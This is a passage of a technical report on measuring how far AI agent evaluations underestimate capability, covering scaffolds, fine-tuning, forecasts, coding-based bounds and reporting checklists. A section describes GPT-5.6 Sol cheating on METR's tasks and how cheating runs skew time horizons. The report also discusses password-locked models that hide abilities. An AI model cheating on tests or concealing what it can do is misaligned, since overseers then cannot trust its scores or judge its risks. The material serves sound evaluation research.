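Which failures count as real depends on the tools available at the time. In 2024, METR's list of real failures included forgetting the goal, trouble using earlier information, and long histories that are hard to compress into the context window. Two years later, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing how the harness kept the model's history. An evaluator using METR's original list could have left some of those failures uncorrected and underestimated the gap.

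Corrections on the test set can also make the gap look too large. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and fails 50. The evaluator calls 20 of the failures spurious, applies a fix that does nothing and reruns only those 20. About ten will pass by luck, raising the score from 50% to about 60%. Counting all 20 as passes without rerunning them would raise it to 70%. A safety evaluator might accept an overestimate of what a model can do, but a fair measurement of the gap requires rerunning all 100 tasks with the fix.

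### Best scaffold minus worst scaffold

Few evaluators have the resources for the whole procedure, and many rely on quicker estimates. The simplest is to run several existing scaffolds and subtract the lowest score from the highest. This produces a gap even when the scaffolds are equally good. If each of three scaffolds solves half of 100 tasks on average, in independent runs, each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest and lowest scores then differ by 1.69 standard errors on average, or about 8.5 points. This average difference grows with the number of scaffolds.

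| Equally good scaffolds | Expected gap with 100 tasks | Expected gap with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 8.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 7.7 points |

These figures are calculated as if every task were a coin flip. On a fixed set of tasks, an agent will solve some every time and others never, so its score varies less by chance. If only a third of the 100 tasks were coin flips, three equally good scaffolds would differ by about 5 points.

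Starace's GAIA comparison addressed part of this problem by using the same random sample of questions for all three scaffolds each time he estimated the uncertainty. That keeps an unusually hard sample from lowering only one scaffold's score. But he took confidence intervals that excluded zero as evidence of a gap, including a borderline one for GPT-5.5. The gap is the highest score minus the lowest, which can never be negative, so its interval will nearly always exclude zero. A better test would randomly swap the scaffold labels within each question many times and count how often the swapped labels give a gap at least as large as the real one.

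Comparing the best and worst of three scaffolds can overestimate or underestimate the elicitation gap. The gap is measured from the setup that the evaluator actually used, so including a broken scaffold in the comparison inflates the estimate. The best of the three may also be far below the best that the budget would allow, which would make the estimate too low.

### Tasks that any scaffold solves

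Another way to estimate the gap is to count the tasks that at least one scaffold solves. Hao and colleagues compared five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 repair tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Only 52 tasks were solved by all five agents. The best agent solved 147, and the five together solved 184. Hao and colleagues treat the 37 tasks that only the other agents solved as ones GPT-4o could do but missed because of the best agent's scaffold.

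Repeated runs of a single scaffold would also solve different tasks. Suppose an agent always solved 48 of the 300 tasks, had a 50% chance of solving each of another 141 and never solved the rest. In five runs, it would on average solve about 185 tasks at least once and about 52 every time. Those totals almost exactly match the reported ones, even though the scaffold never changes. Each run would solve about 118 tasks, close to the 102 to 119 that the four weaker agents solved. Only the best agent's 147 is too high to fit, so that agent probably was better than the others.

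The assumption that nearly half the tasks are coin flips is extreme, and the real agents probably differed in more than luck. But repeated attempts can solve many more tasks than one, as they did for the software agent that Golubev and colleagues trained. Running the best GPT-4o agent five times would provide the missing comparison. If those runs together solved about 184 tasks, there would be no evidence that different scaffolds had helped.

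Even if the scaffolds really differ, no one could score 184, because only the grader knew which of the five answers to submit. The combined results are more useful as a list of tasks for engineers to study. If one scaffold solves a task in nearly every run and another never does, the transcripts may show what the weaker scaffold is missing.

### A little fine-tuning

Small amounts of training can reveal abilities that no prompt has brought out. An evaluator might fine-tune the model on a few dozen successful runs from the development set, then measure how much its test set score changes. This little training mostly elicits abilities the model already has, at least on short tasks.

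The gain from training will overstate the gap if the examples teach the model facts or tricks it didn't know, and understate it if there are too few examples or the training damages other skills. Developers of closed models may allow only limited kinds of training, as OpenAI did in METR's 2024 experiment.

Several checks can help to separate elicitation from learning. The evaluator can plot the score after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. A jump after ten examples followed by a plateau would suggest elicitation, while a steady rise would suggest learning. Training on runs from a different domain would show how much of the gain comes from general habits, such as using tools correctly. If a much weaker model improved as much when trained on the same examples, the gain probably came from learning the task.

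METR suggests testing the whole elicitation procedure on a model trained to hide its ability unless it sees a password. The evaluator works without the password. If the final score is lower than the score with the password, the procedure has missed an ability known to be there. METR doesn't require this test, and passing it wouldn't prove that the procedure can find abilities that are hard to use for other reasons.

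### Old models in new scaffolds

Running an old model in a newer scaffold shows what earlier evaluators missed. The model's weights haven't changed, so better training can't explain the gain. The evaluator should also rerun the old scaffold, because websites, software libraries and graders may have changed since the first test. Apart from sampling error, the difference between the two new runs is a lower bound on the original gap.

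Hindsight can inflate this estimate. By the time someone builds the new scaffold, people may have studied the benchmark for years, and the scaffold's instructions may include advice that fits the benchmark's tasks. Testing on new tasks of the same kind would show how much of the gain is general. The estimate can also be too low, because engineers build new scaffolds for new models. An old model with a small context window may do badly with long instructions and dozens of tools. The method also doesn't measure what more training would have added.

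Comparing scaffolds works best in domains where many people have kept improving them, such as coding. In a neglected domain, there may be no better scaffold to try, and a small measured gap would then show only that nobody has built one.

### From points to computation or months

Ten points may mean a great deal on one benchmark and little on another. One common scale is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to match an improvement made after training. Eli and Joel used it in a write-up for SaferAI's work on risk assessment. If C is the computation used to train the model, e₀ the old setup and e₁ the improved one, the gain is the number k for which

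**S(kC, e₀) = S(C, e₁)**

If the score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in training computation, then

**k = 10^(gap / b)**

With b at 20 points, a scaffold that adds 10 points has the same effect as multiplying training computation by 3.2. The formula requires scores from models that differ only in training computation and were tested in the same old scaffold. Developers rarely publish such scores for agents. Sometimes no value of k exists. For example, no amount of extra training would enable a model without web access to answer questions about yesterday's events.

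Progress in time may be easier to understand. If the old setup gives a time horizon of h₀ and the new one gives h₁, then

**months of progress = doubling time in months × log₂(h₁ / h₀)**

A scaffold that doubles an agent's time horizon from two hours to four equals the progress expected in one doubling time. That is four months at the pace METR had found for software by 2025, or seven at a slower pace of one doubling every seven months. At the faster pace, an increase from two hours to three would equal 2.3 months of progress.

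The doubling time should come from models tested in the old scaffold, because published trends often reflect both better models and better scaffolds. If scaffolds contributed half of the growth, models alone would take eight months to double their horizon instead of four, and the same improvement would equal twice as many months of model progress.

Gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply. Two improvements that are each worth three times the computation would be worth nine times together only if their effects didn't overlap. Eli and Joel call this an important open question and describe their own estimates as very rough. *Frontier Lag* shows how uncertain the result of multiplying effects can be. It multiplies the effects of nine downgrades, lowering a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the effects come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and all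 three comparisons also change the model. The calculation, which the paper offers as an illustration, can't be used to estimate any one model's elicitation gap.

### How a 29-point gap entered a forecast

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known before-and-after figures for an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The best public scaffold known to use the model had scored 62.2%. Such scaffolds typically use more computation and include advice written for the benchmark, so the 29-point difference reflects more than general improvements. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and if the two scores came from different versions, part of the difference would be due to the model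 rather than the scaffold.

Pimpale and colleagues used this distinction to make two forecasts. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

**rating = c × release date + d**

**score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))**

Their low forecast used only the 17 models they had run in the simple scaffold. The high forecast added public leaderboard scores to those results, so its scaffolds varied from point to point and it still included the weak results.

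| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench, January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

In these forecasts, the elicitation gap was 22 months for software repair but only six months for Cybench, a set of computer security tasks. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into improving agents for it. If so, the small gap doesn't show that elicitation on Cybench was already good. They made no high forecast for RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, because no well-elicited scores were public.

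The SWE-bench forecast can be checked against Claude Opus 4.5, which was available by December 2025 and, as noted earlier, scored 76.8% in a minimal scaffold and 80.9% in Anthropic's own test. The low forecast was about 23 points too low, and the high one was about 6 points too high. The forecast gap was 33 points, but the gap for this model was about 4. The comparison is rough because the minimal scaffold was not the one used for the forecast. Still, newer models seem to have learned in training much of what elaborate scaffolds used to supply, so a gap measured on one generation of models is a poor guide to the gap in the next. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that training models to reason at length could make their forecasts too low.

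### When the model cheats

All these measurements assume that an agent has solved every task it passes. METR (2026) could not assume this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. The model's time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated the runs with cheating. R&D World gives the three results.

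| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of rule would shift the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and the largest is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post.

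Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure gives the rate of honest success, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly with the shortcut closed. Counting cheating as success includes skill at exploiting the test in the score. Discarding the runs with cheating may leave a set of tasks that is too easy, because the model may cheat most on tasks it finds hard. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that discarding these runs lost data from some of the most informative tasks.

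Cheating can also distort a comparison between two setups. Suppose a plain prompt produces 40 legitimate successes, 20 cheating runs and 40 failures on 100 tasks, while a prompt that tells the agent to keep trying produces 42, 35 and 23. The gain is 2 percentage points if cheating counts as failure, about 15 if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 17 if cheating counts as success. An evaluator who missed the cheating would report a 17-point gain from elicitation, with 15 of those points coming from additional cheating.

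The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun every setup on the corrected tasks, which would show whether the model can do the work without it. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to alter a task after a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or if people now find the task significantly easier. Without this limit, a developer who wanted a low score could dismiss real successes as cheating. If nobody can repair the tasks, the evaluator should report the score under all three rules.

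### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can rarely tell how much elicitation went into a published score. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, examined papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Of 3,052 papers whose full text could be assessed, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model. About 72% described their prompting strategy. Among papers testing models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model was given tools. Among papers testing reasoning models, only 21% reported whether reasoning was switched on.

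The audit's headline figure, a median "publication elicitation gap" of 10.85 points, measures how outdated or weak the tested models were. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the score of the best model available on the date of the experiment and subtracted the score of the best model that the paper tested. Both scores come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any model with better prompts or tools, so a paper's gap does not depend on how well it elicited its models. A paper that tested the best available model with no tools would have a gap of zero.

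The figure is also sometimes attributed to the wrong set of papers. Starace, for example, describes it as the median for 4,766 papers, but those are the papers whose full text the auditors could retrieve, which they used to calculate the disclosure rates. In the audit's revised results, the median gap is 10.45 points, from 12,668 papers. Most of these didn't give the date of their experiments, so the auditors usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. At the index's average growth of 12.5 points a year over the period, the two medians correspond to about ten months and a little over three months.

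Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want journals to reject papers that omit the exact model, the level of capability being tested or the reasoning setting. They estimate that these three items would add about two sentences to a typical paper. Reports of agent benchmark results need more detail than that, because the scores depend on many other choices.

| What to disclose | What a reader can learn from it |
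|---|---|
| Model version, test date and reasoning setting | Which model the score describes |
| Scaffold version, prompts and tools | Whether a missing or faulty tool could explain failures |
| Limits on tokens, steps and time, and how many runs reached them | Whether the agent ran out of room |
| Attempts per task and how the final answer was chosen | Whether the score includes help from the grader |
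| Hours of elicitation and number of setups tried | How much work went into the score, and how much luck to expect in the best one |
| Scores on both development and test tasks | Whether engineers fitted the agent to particular tasks |
| Crashed, patched and rerun attempts | How far corrections changed the score |
| Definition and rate of cheating, with scores under each rule | How much of the score is honest work |

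Most of these items are already in the evaluator's logs and are easy to publish. The hours spent on elicitation are an exception, because someone has to record them during the work. They are especially important for comparing domains, because a coding score obtained after a year of engineering and a shop score obtained after a week do not measure the two abilities equally well.

METR would also have evaluators describe why the agent fell short in each test run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. They need not rule out that another team could try a hundred ideas and get lucky with one. But if a second team later gets a large gain from a well-known method, the declaration was wrong, and readers have a reason to doubt the evaluator's other low scores.

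## How can the gap be bounded where nobody has tried to close it?

Measuring the gap by experiment requires building or training a better agent, and for many messy tasks nobody has done that. A commenter in the 2025 LessWrong discussion suggested a way to put an upper bound on the gap without that work. Developers have trained models heavily on tasks such as coding, so performance there should be fairly close to what the models can do. An evaluator can then assume, conservatively, that better elicitation would bring the same model up to that level on messy tasks. The commenter thought the resulting bound would often be low enough not to be alarming, but admitted that working out how well performance transfers between domains isn't trivial.

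Nobody in the discussion calculated such a bound, and another participant said it would be difficult to put numbers on it.

### From a coding score to a bound

The evaluator starts with a domain in which the developer has trained the model heavily, usually software. Skilled people then do the messy tasks, or estimate how long they would take. For each messy task, the evaluator looks up how often the model succeeds at coding tasks that take people equally long. If f(t) is the model's success rate on coding tasks of length t, and the messy tasks have lengths t₁, t₂ and so on, then

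**upper estimate of the gap = average of f(tᵢ) − measured score on the messy tasks**

In an invented example, a model has a four-hour time horizon in coding, and its success rate falls with task length as it does in METR's software tasks. An evaluator tests it on 100 event-planning tasks.

| Skilled-human time | Tasks | Success on coding tasks of this length | Measured success in event planning | Upper estimate of the gap |
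|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 77% | 40% | 37 points |
| 4 hours | 40 | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| 16 hours | 20 | 23% | 5% | 18 points |
| All | 100 | 55% | 23% | 32 points |

The measured scores correspond to a horizon of about 35 minutes in event planning, so the bound allows for a sevenfold increase. If the horizon doubles every four months, that equals about 11 months of progress.

The true gap might be 5 points or 30. A safety evaluator may not need to know which, because if an event-planning agent with a 55% success rate would be harmless, so would any weaker one. But if such agents became dangerous at a 50% success rate, the bound would not show whether this one was safe, and somebody would have to do the elicitation.

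### When the bound is too high or too low

A bound that is too high is still correct, though less useful, but one that is too low can lead people to think a dangerous model is safe.

Human working time is an imperfect way to match tasks. If a messy task is harder for a model than a coding task of the same length, full elicitation won't reach the coding score and the bound will be too high. METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks of a given length is consistent with this, although a lack of training could produce the same pattern. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed around April 2025 that horizons might be shorter on much messier tasks than on well-contained ones by a factor of two to four, or less. If the whole shortfall is at most fourfold, so is the part due to elicitation, which would be a tighter limit than the sevenfold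 one in the example. But he made the guess in passing, about an imagined agent in a forecast.

Human time can also make the bound too low. Typing 500 guests' names onto badges might take a person three hours, and the coding curve gives only a 56% chance of success at that length, but a model could do it with a short script. Counting a day spent waiting for a caterer's reply as work causes the same error. The evaluator should exclude waiting from working time and look separately at tasks that are long only because people type slowly.

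The method also assumes that training would work about as well in the new domain as it did in coding. Training will probably work less well where no program can grade the result, such as a party judged by whether guests enjoyed it, which would make the bound too high. The bound could be too low for a simulation with simple rules. For example, a model trained on simulated shops that all use one demand formula might learn the formula and do better than its coding score would suggest.

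The coding score itself may be wrong. Leaked solutions or other inflation would raise the bound, while broken tasks, a poor scaffold or too few tokens would lower it. METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much a few scoring choices can matter.

| Treatment | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual rules | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leave out seven tasks with apparent faults | 3 hours 28 minutes |
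| Count cheating as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR had good reasons for its usual rules. It considered the cheating unambiguous, and it had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, which biases the correction upwards. The confidence interval for the usual result still ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An upper bound should start from the top of that interval, which is more than twice the central estimate and also covers the other three figures in the table.

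An unusual strength in the messy domain would be more serious, because the coding score would not reflect it. The commenter who proposed the bound had not really seen such narrow superhuman abilities, but worried that a decent amount of elicitation might make models much more helpful to somebody building a biological weapon. Models with published weights would then be more dangerous than they seem. A person might need weeks to find and read material that a model absorbed in training. The model's success rate on coding tasks that take weeks might be close to zero, and a bound based on that rate would be far too low. For tasks that depend mainly on knowledge, evaluators need direct tests with experts.

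### Spending more at run time

The case for treating coding scores as well elicited applies only when a model uses about as much computation per task as it did in training. Reinforcement learning should bring out most of what the model can do at that level. Somebody could spend far more on computation for each task, perhaps as much as a human worker's wages or several times that.

The commenter guessed that this might show the abilities that ordinary use would reveal 6 to 12 months later, but that its cost would make it somewhat impractical. If the coding horizon in the event-planning example doubles every four months, 6 to 12 months would raise it from 4 hours to between 11 and 32 hours, and the bound for event planning would rise with it. An evaluator worried about a well-funded attacker should therefore add this allowance, while one worried about ordinary customers could reasonably leave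 it out.

The guess rested partly on the price of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The commenter saw little room for further gains because this setting was already fairly expensive and probably not a terrible use of computation. Another participant objected that a sensible way to spend money today may still be much worse than some other way of spending ten times as much.

METR's results favor the commenter on longer runs. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget until then, but tokens beyond the first 5 million added only modestly to its horizon. Another way to use tokens is to make many attempts and choose the best. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task and got about 10 hours, nearly four times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or about seven and a half months of progress. METR doesn't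 think anyone could build an agent close to this level with a single attempt per task, because the calculation picks the luckiest agent after seeing the results, and some of those results may include cheating.

### Techniques that nobody has found yet

Any such bound depends on the elicitation techniques developers have now. Alfour argued that in three years people will know much better how to use today's models, just as they now know more about the models of three years ago. He thought his critics' failure to name an undiscovered ability mattered only if they had tried hard to find one. In his view, evaluators who rely on their own results are assuming they are better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

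The history of reasoning models supports him. Prompts that asked models to think step by step were common for years, but another forum commenter argued that they never really brought out long reasoning. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers later brought it out, and it was only then that people had a set of about 1,000 worked examples that could do so convincingly through fine-tuning. An evaluator who had based a bound on coding scores from before reinforcement learning was used this way could have set the bound too low, because the technique improved coding as well.

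One participant in the 2025 discussion replied that METR had put a lot of effort into raising scores on its own tasks, and had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. The participant took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold available three years later would not have changed METR's results drastically. In METR's GPT-4 experiments, its own work added 8 points and OpenAI's post-training added 26.

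The reply is good evidence about scaffolds, but the same numbers are also evidence against dismissing unseen techniques altogether. OpenAI gained its 26 points by training an existing base model, so testing only the base model would have missed most of what it could become. The participant partly accepted this. The rise of reasoning models had persuaded them that post-training had left abilities unused, but they were unsure how many remained.

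Another critic of Alfour doubted that models had much hidden ability, having watched them fail for what looked like a lack of intelligence at tasks such as answering questions about unfamiliar codebases with complicated logic. This critic also pointed out that elicitation often means a person writing detailed instructions for one task, so some of the ability in the result belongs to the person. That is a fair reason to exclude such instructions when measuring how well an agent works alone. It matters less when assessing the risk of misuse, since a criminal can write detailed instructions too.

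A third participant suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with maximum elicitation, match current ones. An evaluator could also use old models to test the bound. For each model, the evaluator would calculate the bound from its original coding score, then apply the newest scaffolds and training methods and score it on messy tasks. If the new scores exceeded the bounds for three models out of ten, the method would need a larger allowance for future techniques. If the scores stayed within the bounds, that would be encouraging but would not rule out another discovery with as large an effect as long reasoning.

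Another participant objected that elicitation methods may gradually stop working as models become more capable than today's, even if the models aren't deliberately hiding what they can do. This participant thought safety arguments tend to treat missed ability either as harmless or as deliberate hiding that evaluators would notice. If a model underperformed in coding as well as in messy tasks, the bound would fall along with the coding score. The participant concluded that a rough bound is useful but not enough where people need a high degree of assurance.

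### Margins and developers' assurances

Safety evaluators allow for some of this uncertainty by adding a margin to what they measure. METR's example protocol includes a margin for dangerous abilities that later post-training could unlock. The developer might improve the model before the next evaluation, or malicious or reckless outsiders might do so, particularly if they steal the weights. METR ran its GPT-4 experiments to roughly estimate how much a modest further effort could add.

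A cautious evaluator would allow a margin larger than the 8 points that METR gained. If the errors in the scores before and after METR's work were independent, the true gain could have been as high as about 16 points, though the real range is probably narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks. METR also expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

METR based its margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on time. It wanted to know whether models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans. METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It projected growth from 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using similarly capable models internally. The 97.5th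 percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR set its upper limit at 20 hours. It judged that models below this limit would pose a low risk of either outcome, but it could not exclude a sudden break in the trend.

Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June 2026 did not exceed either figure. Discarding the cheating runs puts it far above both, so the result at best weakly confirms that the margin was large enough.

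METR reasoned about messy tasks much as the LessWrong commenter did. METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what agents could do in the real world, because agents rarely did as well there. The same agents that solved hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. But those agents had only the elicitation of the time, and nobody had trained them heavily for vending machines or parties, so METR's experience can't show that they would stay below their coding level after such training.

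METR also depended on OpenAI for information about elicitation, because it could try public scaffolds such as Codex but could not know what methods OpenAI had developed internally. OpenAI therefore gave METR assurances, including that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance" and had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

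Even a completely honest assurance of this kind is limited to what OpenAI knew in November 2025, and it would not have to mention a technique that gave only a moderate improvement. OpenAI may also have known little about elicitation for business tasks if it had never tried to improve the model's performance on them. A more informative assurance would list the domains in which the developer had trained the model and roughly how much work went into each.

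Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate models for systemic risks. At a minimum, their elicitation should match what relevant misusers could achieve, as well as the scaffolds and tools the developers expect in normal use. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and possible under-elicitation. Company policies can contain similar rules, such as the one mentioned earlier that ties elicitation to the resources of likely misusers.

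The same margin for every domain would be too small for some of them. Adding METR's 8 points to the invented event planner's 23% gives 31%, while the comparison with coding allows for 55%. If a developer's policy called for stronger safeguards at 50%, the model would be well below the threshold by the first calculation and above it by the second.

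## When is a low score a real limit?

The hypothetical event planner scored 23%, and the comparison with coding allowed for a score of up to 55%. But more elicitation might not raise the score, because too little elicitation is only one possible reason for a model to code well and plan events badly. Event planning may be harder than coding. The model may lack a general skill that messy tasks need and coding benchmarks rarely test. Or its coding score may be inflated, which would mean the real gap is smaller.

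If event planning is harder, skilled people with the same tools and information should struggle with it too. Extra elicitation should bring small gains that soon level off, even when the same work raises scores on simpler versions of the task. A graphical interface can add this kind of difficulty, but not for an agent that plans events by email.

If the model lacks a general skill, it should fail in the same way on coding tasks that need that skill. New tools and instructions should help little, but training on one kind of work should reduce the failure in other kinds. The limit would then be real only for someone who can't train the model.

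If the coding score is inflated, it should fall on fresh tasks or when people inspect the work, while the event-planning score stays the same.

### Agents that don't ask for missing information

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a 2026 paper by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale, tests one general skill, finding gaps in a task's instructions. The researchers took 150 software tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks and put three to five gaps in each. In one question, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick a stop must be. Other gaps are ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. Most become apparent only as the agent explores the code or the database. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore, but 11% when it had only the written request.

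The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. A second language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns either the missing fact or the words "irrelevant question". Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. The main measure combines them:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

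An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
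| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

(The paper's text puts the best scores when asking at 38% and 12%, which doesn't quite match its own table.)

The models could do most of the underlying work, so harder coding can't explain the collapse. The same failure also appears in both domains, as the missing-skill explanation predicts. But the pass rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts. It would then pass at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, close to Opus's actual 39%. Resolving each gap 80% of the time would raise that pass rate to about 79%. The benchmark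 also includes only tasks that the reference models almost never passed without asking, so the drop doesn't show how often ordinary work goes wrong this way.

### Instructions helped one agent much more than another

Those results came from SWE-agent, a research scaffold. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with commercial coding agents, most of which have their own tool for asking the user a question. The agents rarely used it. Some scaffolds strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 7% of the tasks in three attempts, and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 3%.

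The team then added its own question tool and detailed instructions on when and how to ask. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%, compared with the 80% to 90% that agents reach with full information. Better scaffolds can therefore reduce the failure, though they helped Claude Code much less than Codex. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, changing only prompts and tools shows an elicitation gap of at least 46 points, unless the team fitted its instructions to these particular tasks. For Opus 4.7, the low score looks much more like a real limit for anyone who can change only prompts and tools.

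The two agents also responded to different wording. Telling Codex that it would fail if it didn't ask raised the number of questions it asked almost tenfold. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. An evaluator who tried only one of these instructions could have concluded that an agent was unable to ask questions when it only tended not to.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) removed information from the written requests of existing tasks and gave agents a simulated user to question. GPT-5.2 recovered its full original score on software tasks by asking often, but most models on most tasks recovered only part of theirs. Gaps in a written request may be easier to notice than gaps that appear halfway through the work.

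### Why training can work where a scaffold doesn't

A scaffold can offer a question tool and repeat a reminder, but it can't identify which of the agent's many small assumptions needs checking. The model has to make that judgement while it works. In Elfeki's study, the GPT models' failures on database tasks mostly began with a wrong assumption that they never checked, so they had no reason to ask. Opus, by contrast, recognised that it was stuck but submitted its answer anyway in 9 of the 20 failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. A scaffold might catch some of those cases by searching the model's reasoning for statements that it is stuck before accepting a submission.

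Training can change a model's judgement about when to ask questions. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap in the task and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. On a task with four gaps, three useful questions and one useless one would earn 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.55 points, while asking nothing would earn zero. Even without the bonus, asking raises the expected score if the question has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant, though a busy manager might want the model to ask only when the chance is higher.

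The researchers trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks in each domain.

| | Before training | After training in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database | 18% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software | 4% | 21% |
| Tasks passed, database | 11% | 24% |
| Tasks passed, software | 1% | 7% |

Training only on database tasks also improved Ask-F1 on software tasks, apparently from 4% to about 12%, based on the paper's chart labels. Training only on software tasks helped with database tasks too. The missing-skill explanation predicts this result, since neither copy had practised the other kind of work.

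The experiment is still small, with gains of about four more tasks passed out of 30 and two out of 30, and the paper reports the transfer result in Ask-F1 rather than tasks passed. Both domains use the same simulated colleague, so the model may have partly learned what kind of question this colleague answers. Testing the trained model with real people would show how much of the skill is general. Scale also has a commercial interest in finding that training works. Nobody has published a similar experiment on Opus or GPT-5.5, so it is unknown whether training would close their remaining gap.

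### What automatic tests leave out

In August 2025 METR compared automatic tests with human review. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a plain ReAct scaffold on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of runs (±19 points), the agent's code passed the project developers' own tests. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions as a project maintainer would and found that none was ready to use.

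Four of the 15 submissions passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers took to do the whole task. Documentation and formatting problems were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, though four is a very small sample.

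METR published a larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%. Even after this correction, the rates were about 24 percentage points below the scores from automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Approval rates also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was fragile and lost statistical significance when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

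An automated grader can score only what its checks cover, and reinforcement learning on those scores doesn't reward a model for doing the rest of the work. This makes comparisons with messy tasks uneven, because a coding test may check only part of the work, while a shop's final balance reflects all of it. In this report's opening hypothetical example, if reviewers would reject half of the coding work that passed the tests, the coding score would fall from 80% to 40%, and its lead over shopkeeping would shrink from 50 points to 10.

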